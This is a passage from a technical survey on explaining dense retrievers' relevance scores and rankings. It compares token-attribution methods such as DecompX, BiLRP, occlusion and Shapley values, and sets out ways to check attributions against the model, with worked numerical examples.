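These zeros are debatable. Without the second token, the neuron would have output 2, so that token switched the neuron off, but neither attribution reflects this. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same two zeros, because the neuron stays off along the whole straight path, so the problem is not specific to DecompX.

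BERT uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that rarely outputs exactly zero. Under GELU, the shares 2 and −3 become about 0.32 and −0.48. The derivation assumes that the activation function never falls as its input rises. GELU falls for some negative inputs, but Modarressi and colleagues ignore this because its values there are small.

### Other lines through the same point

A line through the origin is one of several ways to keep the sum exact. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) uses the tangent to the activation function. A tangent usually does not pass through the origin, so the method puts its intercept and all the biases into a separate term that belongs to no token. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides each neuron's output among the tokens with a softmax, which turns any set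 of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one.

The rules can give very different results. In this example, a GELU neuron receives 3 from one token and −2 from another, and puts out 0.841 (figures rounded):

| Rule | First token | Second token | No token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin (Modarressi and colleagues) | 2.524 | −1.683 | 0 |
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | 3.250 | −2.167 | −0.242 |
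| Softmax (Hong and colleagues) | 0.836 | 0.006 | 0 |

Every row adds up to the same output. The first two rules give the two tokens contributions of opposite sign, while the softmax rule gives the second token a tiny contribution with the same sign as the output. Softmax fractions are always positive, so at this step a token can never receive credit of the opposite sign to the neuron's output. That seems a drawback for retrieval, where a reader may want to know which words lowered a score.

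The components reconstruct the model's vectors exactly under all three rules, so exact reconstruction can't be what makes one of the rules faithful. Hong and colleagues give it as their reason for describing their method as faithful and complete.

### From shares to an attribution matrix

In a classifier, DecompX carries the shares through the final layers that produce the label. A retriever has no such layers, so the shares go straight into pooling. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) adapts DecompX to retrievers in this way. It displays the dot products of the decomposed query and document vectors as a heatmap, which it uses to look for patterns in retrieval failures.

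With average pooling, as in the retriever Contriever, a document token's share of the embedding is the average of its shares at all positions:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{i\leftarrow l}$$

With pooling by a special token, as in Dragon+, it is the share at that token's position alone. If $u_k$ are the query's shares, computed in the same way, the score is

$$s(q,d) = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} u_k\cdot v_l$$

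In the running example, "cheap" has the shares (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) at the document's two positions. These average to (0.75, 0), and both this share and the matrix are the same as under integrated Jacobians.

Tracing also works for single-token pooling, where the easy split fails, because the pooled vector itself contains shares from many tokens.

Cosine similarity again rescales every cell by the embeddings' lengths. This treats the lengths as constants, as DecompX does with the standard deviation, and has the same weakness.

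The matrix includes rows and columns for the special tokens that BERT-style models add to every text, and the values in them can be large. In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) applied BiLRP to a mean-pooled BERT model that had not been fine-tuned for similarity. When they totalled the interactions, the strongest positive one was between the separator tokens that mark the ends of the two texts. Hiding these tokens makes the matrix easier to read, but the remaining cells no longer add up to the score.

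BERT's input vector for a token is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, so any credit for the position is assigned to the word that occupies it. The decomposition could instead start with a separate share for each, which would be worth the extra computation when studying position effects.

### BiLRP: passing relevance backwards

DecompX works forwards from the words. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works backwards from an output. It starts with the output's value, called its relevance, and each neuron passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

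$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the lower layer and $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $k$ above. If neuron $k$ has a relevance of 1 and received contributions of 3 and −2, it passes down 3 and −2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, is completeness applied to every step.

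Ordinary LRP explains one number that depends on one input. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended it to similarity scores, at first for images. BiLRP runs LRP separately for each coordinate $m$ of the embedding. For the document, each run gives every token $l$ a relevance $R_{lm}$, its contribution to that coordinate. The same procedure on the query gives $R_{km}$. For each coordinate, BiLRP then multiplies every query token's relevance by every document token's relevance, which is an outer product, and adds up the resulting tables:

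$$A_{kl} = \sum_{m} R_{km}R_{lm}$$

In the running example, the document embedding is (0.75, 0.25). The 0.75 comes entirely from "cheap" and the 0.25 from "airfare". The query embedding is (0.5, 0.5), where the first 0.5 comes from "cheap" and the second from "flights". The first coordinate therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to the score for the pair "cheap"–"cheap", and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for "flights"–"airfare".

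For text encoders, Vasileiou and Eberle took their rules for attention and normalisation from *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022). These rules treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalisation as constants as relevance passes through those layers. For GELU, the rule assigns relevance in proportion to the activation, which amounts to DecompX's line through the origin. To implement the rules, a programmer marks these quantities as constants for the backward pass and then multiplies the gradient by the input, which leaves the encoder's output unchanged.

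These are the same quantities that DecompX freezes. Once they are constant, the whole encoder is a linear function of its input vectors plus a constant vector:

$$e(d) = \sum_l M_l\, d_l + c_d$$

where $d_l$ is now the input vector of token $l$ and $c_d$ collects the effect of all the biases. DecompX computes the products $M_l d_l$ from the input upwards, while BiLRP computes them from the output downwards, one coordinate at a time. Apart from the biases, the two should therefore give the same token matrix whenever they use the same rules. Opitz and colleagues recommend treating different explanation methods as independent pieces of evidence. These two are not independent, so agreement between them shows mainly that the code is correct.

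### Why the ordinary gradient is not enough

The simpler alternative to BiLRP is a method that Eberle and colleagues call Hessian × Product. It multiplies each pair of input coordinates by the score's second derivative with respect to both:

$$H_{ii'} = x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}$$

For a dot product of embeddings, this method performs the same outer-product calculation as BiLRP, but it uses ordinary gradients and treats no part of the network as constant. It takes gradients only at the actual texts, whereas integrated Jacobians average them along a path. The attributions sum exactly to the score for ReLU networks without biases, because the gradient times the input equals the output.

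Layer normalisation breaks this. Doubling a vector leaves its normalised version practically unchanged, so the slopes multiplied by the inputs must add up to almost nothing. Ali and colleagues derive how much relevance remains below a normalisation step:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. Individual attributions can still be large, but they cancel out. In BERT, the residual connection also passes through the normalisation, so no route avoids the problem. The division by length in cosine similarity has the same effect, and an implementation of BiLRP has to freeze the length as well.

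Attention causes a less drastic error. A token affects the result through both its vector and the attention weight it receives. The ordinary gradient counts both effects, so the total can be larger or smaller than the output.

Vasileiou and Eberle found no relation between total Hessian × Product relevance and the embedding values it should explain on 300 samples from a sentence similarity test. With BiLRP, the relation was linear, though not exact. BiLRP also did better in their tests of the individual attributions.

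The original BiLRP also adds a fraction $\gamma$ of each positive weight to that weight before dividing the relevance, which reduces spurious negative contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 and its two inputs contribute 3 and −2, setting $\gamma$ = 0.5 changes the contributions to 4.5 and −2, so the inputs receive relevances of 1.8 and −0.8 instead of 3 and −2. With $\gamma$ = 0, the method reduces to Hessian × Product on the networks it was designed for. The transformer version omits this adjustment, so its advantage over Hessian × Product comes from the frozen quantities.

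### What happens to the biases

DecompX's matrix adds up to the score exactly, apart from rounding. BiLRP's does not, because relevance that belongs to a bias goes to no token. With $c_q$ and $c_d$ as the accumulated effects of the biases in the two texts, the total of the matrix is

$$s(q,d) - e(q)\cdot c_d - c_q\cdot e(d) + c_q\cdot c_d$$

This has the same form as the four-term difference that integrated Jacobians divide, with the accumulated biases in place of the reference embeddings. When Vasileiou and Eberle set all the biases to zero, the discrepancy disappeared, which confirms that the biases caused it. But removing the biases changes the model, so doing this can't explain the original one.

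For a retriever, keeping the biases separate, as Oh and Schuler do for language models, seems more informative than dividing them among the tokens, as DecompX does. If the biases push both embeddings in a similar direction, part of the score comes from the match between the two texts' biases and would be there for many other pairs of texts. DecompX assigns this part to cells labelled with words. Keeping the biases separate adds one row and one column to the matrix, and the cell where they meet shows how much of the score comes from biases alone. The cells still add up exactly to the score, as they do with DecompX.

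### What each method costs

BiLRP needs one backward pass per embedding dimension for each text, or 1,536 passes for a pair in a model with 768 dimensions. Vasileiou and Eberle report that this takes about two minutes on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Integrated Jacobians need the same number of passes for each integration step. Both methods can reuse a text's results in other pairs. Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of passes by adding a random projection to 100 dimensions at the end of their image model, and found that this gave enough detail in that setting. The projection preserves dot products only approximately, so the score being explained changes slightly.

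DecompX carries one share per token through the encoder, so a text of 100 tokens takes roughly as much computation as 100 ordinary forward passes. It should therefore need less computation than BiLRP for texts under about 768 tokens in a model of this size. Memory is harder to manage because every position holds a share from every token. At BERT's width and four bytes per number, one layer's shares take about 31 megabytes for 100 tokens and about 3.1 terabytes for 32,000. A version without biases could process a few tokens' shares at a time, but the rule for distributing the biases requires all the shares at once.

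A user who only needs the total for each document token for one query can avoid most of this. With the query embedding held fixed and the usual quantities frozen, a single backward pass from the score gives all the totals.

### Credit for directing attention

Because both methods freeze the attention weights, a token can receive credit for its own content but not for its influence on where other content goes. When attention copies content from one position to another, the copied token gets the credit, and the tokens that made the attention weight high get none for doing so. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that, under their rule, the query side of attention appears disconnected and receives zero relevance.

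Suppose a retriever pools by a special token, which takes 0.8 of its content from a word with vector (1, 0) and 0.2 from a word with vector (0, 1). A third word contributes no content, but without it the proportions would be 0.2 and 0.8. For a query with embedding (1, 0), the score is 0.8. Both methods assign all of it to the first word and nothing to the third, although deleting the third word would lower the score to 0.2.

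This could matter a lot for words like "not", "born" or "where", which may determine which other words count. A low attribution for such a word is weak evidence that the retriever ignores it. A high attribution for a content word is safer to interpret, because the word's content did reach the embedding, but it doesn't show why the retriever selected that word.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between decomposition methods and plain gradients. Decomposition methods divide the prediction itself but must treat parts of the model as constants, while plain gradients avoid this simplification but describe only the effect of small changes. Integrated Jacobians divide a definite quantity without freezing attention, but they need a reference input and many more passes through the model. If they give a word much more credit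 than DecompX does, the word's influence on attention could be the reason, but so could the reference input. Deleting the word tests whether it affects the score at all.

### Current decoder-based retrievers

Many of the strongest retrievers are now decoders with billions of parameters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) chose Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b as its embedding models for their results on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark. No published work appears to apply DecompX or BiLRP to retrievers of this kind. Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test DecompX even on GPT-2. Vasileiou and Eberle applied BiLRP to one decoder, SGPT, but it has only 125 million parameters and pools by averaging. They also used no special rule for its activation function, so the correspondence with DecompX does not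 hold for that model.

Some parts of a modern decoder are easy to trace. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size without subtracting the mean, so tracing through it only requires freezing that size. For last-token pooling, we take the shares at the last position.

The feed-forward network is harder. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the form used in Llama, Qwen and Gemma:

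$$f = W_{\text{down}}(g\odot u), \qquad g = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x), \quad u = W_{\text{up}}\,x$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The same input produces both the signal $u$ and the gate $g$ that scales it, so DecompX's line for a function of one number doesn't cover this step. One solution is to freeze the gate and pass the shares through $u$. The sum stays exact, but tokens then get no credit for their effect on the gate, just as they get none for their effect on the attention weights. Gemma-2 also has extra normalisation steps inside each layer, which need freezing too. Adapting a decomposition to another model can mean deriving it again, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) had to do with two older ones for Llama and Qwen.

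DePass is the closest existing substitute. Hong and colleagues ran it on Llama and Qwen2 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, mostly to explain next-word predictions and the models' internal signs of truthfulness. It can also project a vector onto any chosen direction and divide the result among the input tokens. If the vector is a document's embedding and the direction is the query's embedding, that projection is the relevance score, so the method should work on retrievers with little change. Its softmax rule would still have difficulty with words that count against a match.

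The main obstacle to using BiLRP is the amount of computation, since a retriever with 4,096 embedding dimensions needs 8,192 backward passes per pair. The LRP rules are becoming easier to apply. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, on language models that also take images. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies LRP to the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients, so programmers do not have to rewrite each architecture.

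Token-level scores exist for one current decoder-based retriever, but they are of a different kind. *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) combines token matches with whole-text scores to search stored memories with Qwen3-Embedding-4B. In one example, removing the contributions of six query tokens moved the relevant memory from rank 1 to rank 32, while removing only the contribution of "progress" left it at rank 1. Because the encodings stayed the same, the experiment shows which terms of the final sum mattered, as with ColBERT, but not which input words contributed to those terms.

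## Attributing scores and rankings by removing words

Gradient and decomposition methods need access to the encoder's internals. A user who can only submit texts and read their scores can still remove a word and see how the score changes. Unlike DecompX and BiLRP, removal can also credit a word that affects the score only by directing attention to other words, because the encoder recomputes attention weights for the altered text.

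### One word at a time

Occlusion takes the drop in score after removing token $j$ as that token's attribution:

$$\phi_j = s(q,d) - s(q,d_{\setminus j})$$

Removing each token in turn from a 100-token document takes 101 encodings, including one of the full document. *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers* (Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2024) applies occlusion to several rankers, including TCT-ColBERT, a dense retriever that learned from ColBERT but keeps only one vector per text. The researchers chose occlusion over the regression-based method LIME mainly because it runs faster. They divided each drop in score by the full document's score, which makes sense only if that score is well above zero. To select several sentences from a long document, they removed the sentence with the largest effect and then measured the others again without it.

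Removing a query token $i$ as well gives a value for a pair of tokens:

$$s(q,d) - s(q_{\setminus i},d) - s(q,d_{\setminus j}) + s(q_{\setminus i},d_{\setminus j})$$

This is the four-term difference behind integrated Jacobians, with shortened texts in place of the reference inputs.

### What takes the word's place

In the "cheap airfare" example, where the encoder blends half of "cheap" into "airfare", the score is 0.5. If we delete "cheap", the document is just "airfare", its embedding is (0, 1), and the score is still 0.5. If we delete "airfare" instead, the embedding is (1, 0) and the score is again 0.5. By this measure, neither word contributes anything. But if we replace the removed word with a blank that has a zero vector, the score drops by 0.375 for "cheap" and 0.125 for "airfare", the same totals we found by tracing.

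The difference comes from averaging. Leaving contextualisation aside, let $c_j$ be the dot product of the query embedding with document token $j$, so that the score is the average of the $c_j$. Deleting one of $n$ tokens then changes the score by

$$s - s_{\setminus j} = \frac{c_j - s}{n-1}$$

Deleting a word gives it a positive attribution only if it matches the query better than the document's average word, and the attributions of all the words add up to zero. Replacing each word in turn with a blank instead gives it an attribution of $c_j/n$, and these add up to the score. Deletion is therefore the right test for a writer deciding whether to cut a word, but a poor way to divide the score among the words.

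Encoders have no perfectly neutral token to put in place of a removed word. The mask token is a common substitute, but BERT learned to predict the words behind masks. *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) masked every query word in the documents and then ranked the documents with a cross-encoder. NDCG@10, which measures how well the first ten results put relevant documents on top, fell by only about 20 points, to 49.89 out of 100. The model may have predicted the missing words from their context, or the remaining words may have been enough. Either way, a small drop after masking a word doesn't show that the model didn't use it.

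Encoders are normally set to ignore padding tokens, so replacing a word with one is equivalent to deleting the word, except that later words keep their position numbers. If the encoder does process the padding, its input includes a token that it rarely or never processed in training.

Deletion also shortens the document, and some retrievers may respond to length. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for cataloguing tasks, controls for this by removing the terms that name each document's category from one version and the same number of random tokens from another. The same control would work for a retriever. If deleting "airfare" lowers a score by 0.05 and deleting a random word lowers it by 0.04 on average, most of the drop has little to do with "airfare".

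### Words that work together

Suppose the query is "hot dog" and the document is about sausage stands. The score is 0 with neither query word, 0.2 with "hot" alone, 0.3 with "dog" alone and 0.9 with both. Removing "hot" from the full query lowers the score by 0.6, and removing "dog" lowers it by 0.7. These drops add up to 1.3, more than the full score of 0.9, because both include the 0.4 that the words add only when they appear together.

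Shapley values avoid the double counting by averaging the amount each word adds over every order of adding the words. The word "hot" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.4. The word "dog" adds 0.3 and 0.7 in the same two cases, so its attribution is 0.5.

| | "hot" | "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Removing each word from the full query | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
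| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For $n$ tokens, with $v(S)$ as the score when only the tokens in $S$ are present, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The values always add up to the score of the full text minus the score of the empty text, which serves as the reference input. The empty text rarely scores exactly zero, because the encoder still processes its special tokens.

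Splitting the joint 0.4 equally is a convention. Deleting one word lowers the score by 0.6 or 0.7, but no deletion lowers it by the Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.5. The two methods differ more when words are redundant. If either of two synonyms alone scores 0.8 and both together score 0.9, single removals give each synonym 0.1 and Shapley values give each 0.45. The 0.1 would mislead someone looking for the words behind the score, and the 0.45 would mislead someone planning to delete one of the synonyms.

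### Sampling, and fitting a line

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of tokens, which is practical for queries. In the four datasets that Randl and colleagues used, queries average 6.4 to 7.5 words. A seven-word query has 128 subsets, and because the document embeddings are already in the index, 128 short encodings are enough to explain its score against every document. A 56-word passage has about 7 × 10¹⁶ subsets, so for documents we have to estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Randl and colleagues preferred integrated gradients for the retriever partly because the number of passes doesn't grow with the length of the text.

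LIME, another sampling method, removes random sets of words, scores the altered texts, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present. The model's coefficients are the attributions. *Jevidence* (2026), which explains models that make decisions about documents, describes the full procedure. For a document of $m$ units, each sample removes a random number of them between 1 and $m$. The fit includes the intact text with a weight of 1 and gives the other samples less weight the more they differ from it. By the paper's formula, a copy missing a tenth of its units has a weight of 0.98, one missing half 0.50, and one missing nine tenths 0.02. A ridge penalty also pulls the coefficients towards zero, so they need not add up to the score.

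With these weights and no penalty, LIME gives almost exactly 0.6 and 0.7 for "hot dog", the same as single removals, because the empty query has practically no weight. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model but chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A sample that keeps $k$ of $m$ units has the weight

$$\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{k}\,k\,(m-k)}$$

which is the same for $k$ as for $m-k$. A text with two words left therefore counts as much as one with two words missing, although a retriever trained on ordinary passages has seen very little like the former. LIME relies less on such fragments, but its coefficients have no fixed total.

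Published sample sizes differ widely. Singh and Anand (2018), in *EXS*, used 2,000 altered copies per document. Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, needed 65,536 samples to get reference values that stayed stable between runs, for rankers with 46 or 136 input features. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Better sampling also helps. Randl and colleagues, who attributed a language model's answers to the retrieved documents, got significantly more accurate values by drawing each subset together with its complement and averaging several fits. The simplest stability check is to repeat the whole calculation with a new random seed and see which words keep their rank.

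### Words or larger pieces

Tokens can be too small to remove sensibly. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) computed Shapley-style values for nine inputs to a model that judges whether a document answers a question. When the question "Who directed Titanic?" was paired with a correct document, the token "Titan", the first piece of "Titanic", received −0.459 in the question and −0.284 in the document. The paper suggests that this happened because film titles were rare in the training data. That may be right, but masking "Titan" alone leaves the fragment "ic", so some of the effect could come from the broken word.

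Using whole words as units solves this problem, but it still splits phrases like "hot dog", whose meaning depends on the words together. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues argue that word-level attribution is inefficient for long texts and misses meaning that spans several words. Their tool lets users choose the units.

Pandian and colleagues compared sentences with five-word windows as the units for occlusion. They rescored each passage using only the pieces occlusion had picked out (one sentence or six windows) and measured how well the new order of the top ten agreed with the original, where 1 is perfect agreement. BM25 is the standard keyword-matching formula, and the two Mono models are cross-encoders.

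| Ranker | One sentence | Six word windows |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.400 | 0.303 |
| ColBERT | 0.450 | 0.279 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| MonoT5 | 0.348 | 0.184 |
| MonoElectra | 0.417 | 0.264 |

Sentences gave higher agreement than windows for every ranker. Pandian and colleagues suggest that neural rankers favour well-formed text, but that can't be the whole reason, because BM25 ignores word order and also did better with sentences. The dense retriever had the lowest agreement of any ranker when sentences were used, and nearly the lowest when windows were used. One sentence evidently leaves out much of the information from the passage that the retriever encodes in its single vector.

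Larger units also reduce the computation, since ten sentences have only 1,024 subsets. But a group's attribution isn't always the sum of its words' attributions. *groupShapley* (2021) proves that the two are equal under certain conditions, and *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* traces the conflicts to interactions between the inputs. Suppose a score is 0.9 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word's Shapley value is 0.3. If we treat the first two words as one phrase, the phrase and the third word each get 0.45, so the third word's value rises by half only because the grouping changed.

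Grouping features can also change their order of importance. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) found that, in a model of credit card data, the credit limit ranked above each of six bill amounts but below the six as a group. A claim that one word mattered most therefore depends on how the rest of the text was divided.

### From a score to a ranking

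A listwise attribution divides up the order of a whole result list. Heuss and colleagues remove the same features from every document at once, rank the documents again, and reduce the change to a single number, which takes the place of the score in the Shapley formula. Their default is Kendall's tau:

$$v(S) = \tau(\pi,\pi_S) = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $\pi$ is the original order, $\pi_S$ is the order with only the features in $S$, $C$ is the number of document pairs in the same order in both lists, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. A feature gets a high value if the original order depends on it. Other value functions explain other aspects of the list, such as which documents are in the top ten or where one document ranks.

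Heuss and colleagues built an artificial ranker of job candidates to show why the difference between explaining scores and explaining rankings matters. The ranker usually multiplies a candidate's score by 0.1 if they don't meet the job requirements. In a list where everyone met them, ordinary SHAP still credited meeting the requirements, because each score depended on it. The listwise version gave this feature a value close to zero, because it couldn't affect the order. The word "shingles" may have mattered less than expected to ColBERT's ranking for the same reason.

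Yüksel and Kamps describe a ranking by adding up each token's attributions over the top 25 documents. These totals don't reliably show which tokens affect the order, since a token that raises all 25 scores equally gets a large total but doesn't change the order.

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a related method, RankSHAP, that uses NDCG as its value function. With $g_r$ as the relevance grade of the document at rank $r$, NDCG is

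$$\sum_r \frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

divided by the same sum for the ideal order. Suppose documents A, B and C have grades 2, 1 and 0. Swapping A and B lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.86, while swapping B and C lowers it only to 0.95. Kendall's tau falls to 0.33 in both cases. NDCG suits users who mostly read the first few results. It also needs grades from somewhere. If they come from human judges, the attribution explains how good the ranking is, and if they come from the model's own order, it explains what the model did.

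According to the survey, RankSHAP consistently had higher fidelity than RankingSHAP, where fidelity means how well a linear combination of the top features reproduces the original ranking. This supports using RankSHAP to summarise a ranking in a few words, but its NDCG objective may still be the wrong one for someone who cares about the order further down the ranking.

Removing every word from every document makes all the documents tie. If the software breaks ties by keeping the original order, tau is 1 for both the empty and the full texts, so the attributions add up to zero. This can be avoided by counting tied pairs as neither agreement nor disagreement and setting tau to 0 when everything ties.

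*NEAT-IR* (Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues, 2026) shows how far scores and rankings can diverge. It used 26 traditional features, such as word overlap and BM25, to predict ColBERT's behaviour on 48,250 query–passage pairs. The features explained 28% of the variance in the scores. The most influential were the query's length and the average rarity of its words, which are the same for every passage and so can't affect how passages are ranked for a given query. A second model, trained to reproduce the ranking, relied mainly on how well each passage matched the query. Its NDCG was 0.99, but each query had only five passages, and its tau of 0.38 means that it put only about 69% of pairs of passages in the right order.

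### Shared groups of passages

Listwise methods need features that occur in many documents, as words do, but sentences rarely recur word for word. *Listwise Explanation of Embedding-Based Rankings via Semantic Chunk Grouping* (Kim, Yoo and Kwak, 2026) addresses this with ChunkGroupSHAP, which groups chunks of text with related meanings across documents and treats each group as one feature in a listwise Shapley calculation. In a search for cheap flights, for example, the passages about baggage fees from ten travel sites could form one group. Masking the group would remove those passages from all ten documents at once and show how much the documents' order depended on them.

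Kim and colleagues tested the method with E5, a family of dense embedding models, and with BM25. Their datasets were MS MARCO (web search), FinanceBench and FinQA (financial reports) and AILACaseDocs (court cases). Single words were the best unit for BM25, groups formed across the whole corpus were best for dense rankers, and groups formed separately for each query were best for varied web results.

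This makes sense because BM25's score is a sum over matching words, unlike a dense retriever's. The BM25 result seems to conflict with Pandian and colleagues' finding that sentences have an advantage, but they compared sentences with five-word windows rather than single words, and they selected evidence within each passage separately.

For dense retrievers, the finding is a good reason to start with groups when the question is which evidence a ranking depended on. A group's value doesn't show whether the retriever responded to the meaning of the passages or to a word they share, so a user who suspects literal matching still has to test individual words. The results also depend on the choice of groups, since merging two can change the value of a third, as in the three-word example.

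### Why one document beat another

The comparison of "cheap airfare" with "cheap trips" divided the gap between two scores. Cheng (2026) points out in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* that a ranking depends only on these gaps, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. In a linear ranker, each factor contributes its weight times the first document's value minus the second's. If two factors contribute 3 and −2, the gap is 1, and the first document ranks higher even though the second factor favors the other document.

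Shapley values extend this to nonlinear rankers easily, because the Shapley value of a difference is the difference of the Shapley values. Suppose a second document, about keeping dogs cool in summer, scores 0.4 for "hot", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.8 for both:

| | "hot" | "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage stands | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dogs in summer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

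Like "cheap" in the earlier comparison, "dog" has the largest attribution in both documents but contributes nothing to the gap. But deleting "dog" from the query puts the sausage document behind, 0.2 to 0.4. On its own, "dog" favours the summer document by 0.3, and when "hot" is present it favours the sausage document by 0.3, so its average contribution to the gap is zero. Cheng proves that, for nonlinear rankers, dividing the gap among factors along a path gives the same result for every path only if the factors don't interact. Here they interact strongly, so the single deletions are worth reporting next to the Shapley values.

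For document words, *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling* (2018) scores each term in both documents and subtracts one score from the other. EXS alters only the higher-ranked document and labels each altered copy by whether it still ranks above the other document. For the query "rail strikes", it identified "railway" and "union" as the words that put one news article above another. This shows which words keep the higher-ranked document ahead, but EXS never alters the lower-ranked document, so it can't identify a word there that lowered its score.

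The ranking of two documents is hardest to explain when their scores are close. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021), which explains preferences between documents with general rules of good retrieval, found that its explanations fitted poorly when the score difference was small. Sampling error makes this worse for Shapley values, because an error of 0.02 in each document's attributions hardly matters for a score of 0.9 but can obscure a gap of 0.01. When the features are query words, using the same random subsets for both documents lets some of the error cancel.

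## Checking an attribution against the model

Every method described so far produces numbers for any query and document, whether or not the numbers are right. A user can check them by adding them up, by altering the text and scoring it again, and by trying the method on a model that follows a known rule. The addition is a sensible first check because it takes almost no computation, and if the numbers fail it, the later tests are pointless.

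### The sum check

The total of the matrix should equal the quantity that the method divides. That quantity is the score for DecompX, the four-term difference for integrated Jacobians, and the score minus the terms for the accumulated biases for BiLRP. Comparing every total with the score will show a surplus of about one in a correct matrix from an unmodified sentence encoder.

If a gap remains after comparing the right quantities, the likely causes are too few integration steps, a mistake in the code, or special tokens missing from the display. In a good result reported by Opitz and colleagues, 50 steps brought the total to within 0.001 of a similarity of 0.618.

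Passing the check proves little about individual cells, because it constrains only their sum. A ten-token query and a hundred-token document give a matrix of a thousand cells, which would still pass if its cells were shuffled at random. Möller and colleagues computed matrices at different depths of one encoder. With enough steps, these matrices all add up to the same score, although their cells differ, often in sign.

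A stricter version of this check compares vectors. Integrated Jacobians and DecompX give each token a share of its text's embedding, and the shares have to add up correctly in every coordinate. For a model with 768 dimensions, that is 768 equations per text, which can expose errors that happen to cancel in the dot product. Checks based on sums still can't show that the credit went to the right words, because swapping the shares of two tokens would leave every sum unchanged.

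### Removing the top tokens

To find that out, the user has to change the text. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, defined two measures for this. Both start from the set $R$ of tokens with the highest attributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when $R$ is missing, and sufficiency is the drop when only $R$ is left. For a retriever, we can put the relevance score in place of the class probability and hold the query fixed:

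$$\text{comp} = s(q,d) - s(q,d_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{suff} = s(q,d) - s(q,d_R)$$

Here $d_{\setminus R}$ is the document without the top tokens and $d_R$ contains only those tokens. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Suppose a document scores 0.80, falls to 0.50 without its top tokens, and scores 0.70 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.10. The top tokens nearly reproduce the full score by themselves, but the two partial scores add up to 1.20, which is 0.40 more than the full score, so much of the document seems to repeat what the top tokens contribute.

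That conclusion depends on what an empty document would score. If it scores 0, the overlap is real. If it scores 0.40, the words add only 0.40 to the full score. The top tokens alone add 0.30 and the remaining words alone add 0.10, so there is no overlap. The same three scores fit both cases, so the user has to score an empty document too.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, a framework for testing explanations of language models, build this floor into their measure:

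$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(q,d_R) - s(q,\varnothing)}{s(q,d) - s(q,\varnothing)}$$

In the example, the top tokens retain 0.875 of the score with a floor of 0 and 0.75 with a floor of 0.40. The ratio becomes unstable when a document scores barely more than an empty one, so it is less useful for poor matches.

The result also depends on how many tokens count as the top ones. *ERASER* averages over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses one to five tokens for short texts and 1% to 5% of the tokens for long ones. That paper also measures drops in log-probability, so the two measures evidently don't need an output between 0 and 1. A user should choose the cut-offs before seeing the results, because it's easy to find one that makes a preferred method look better.

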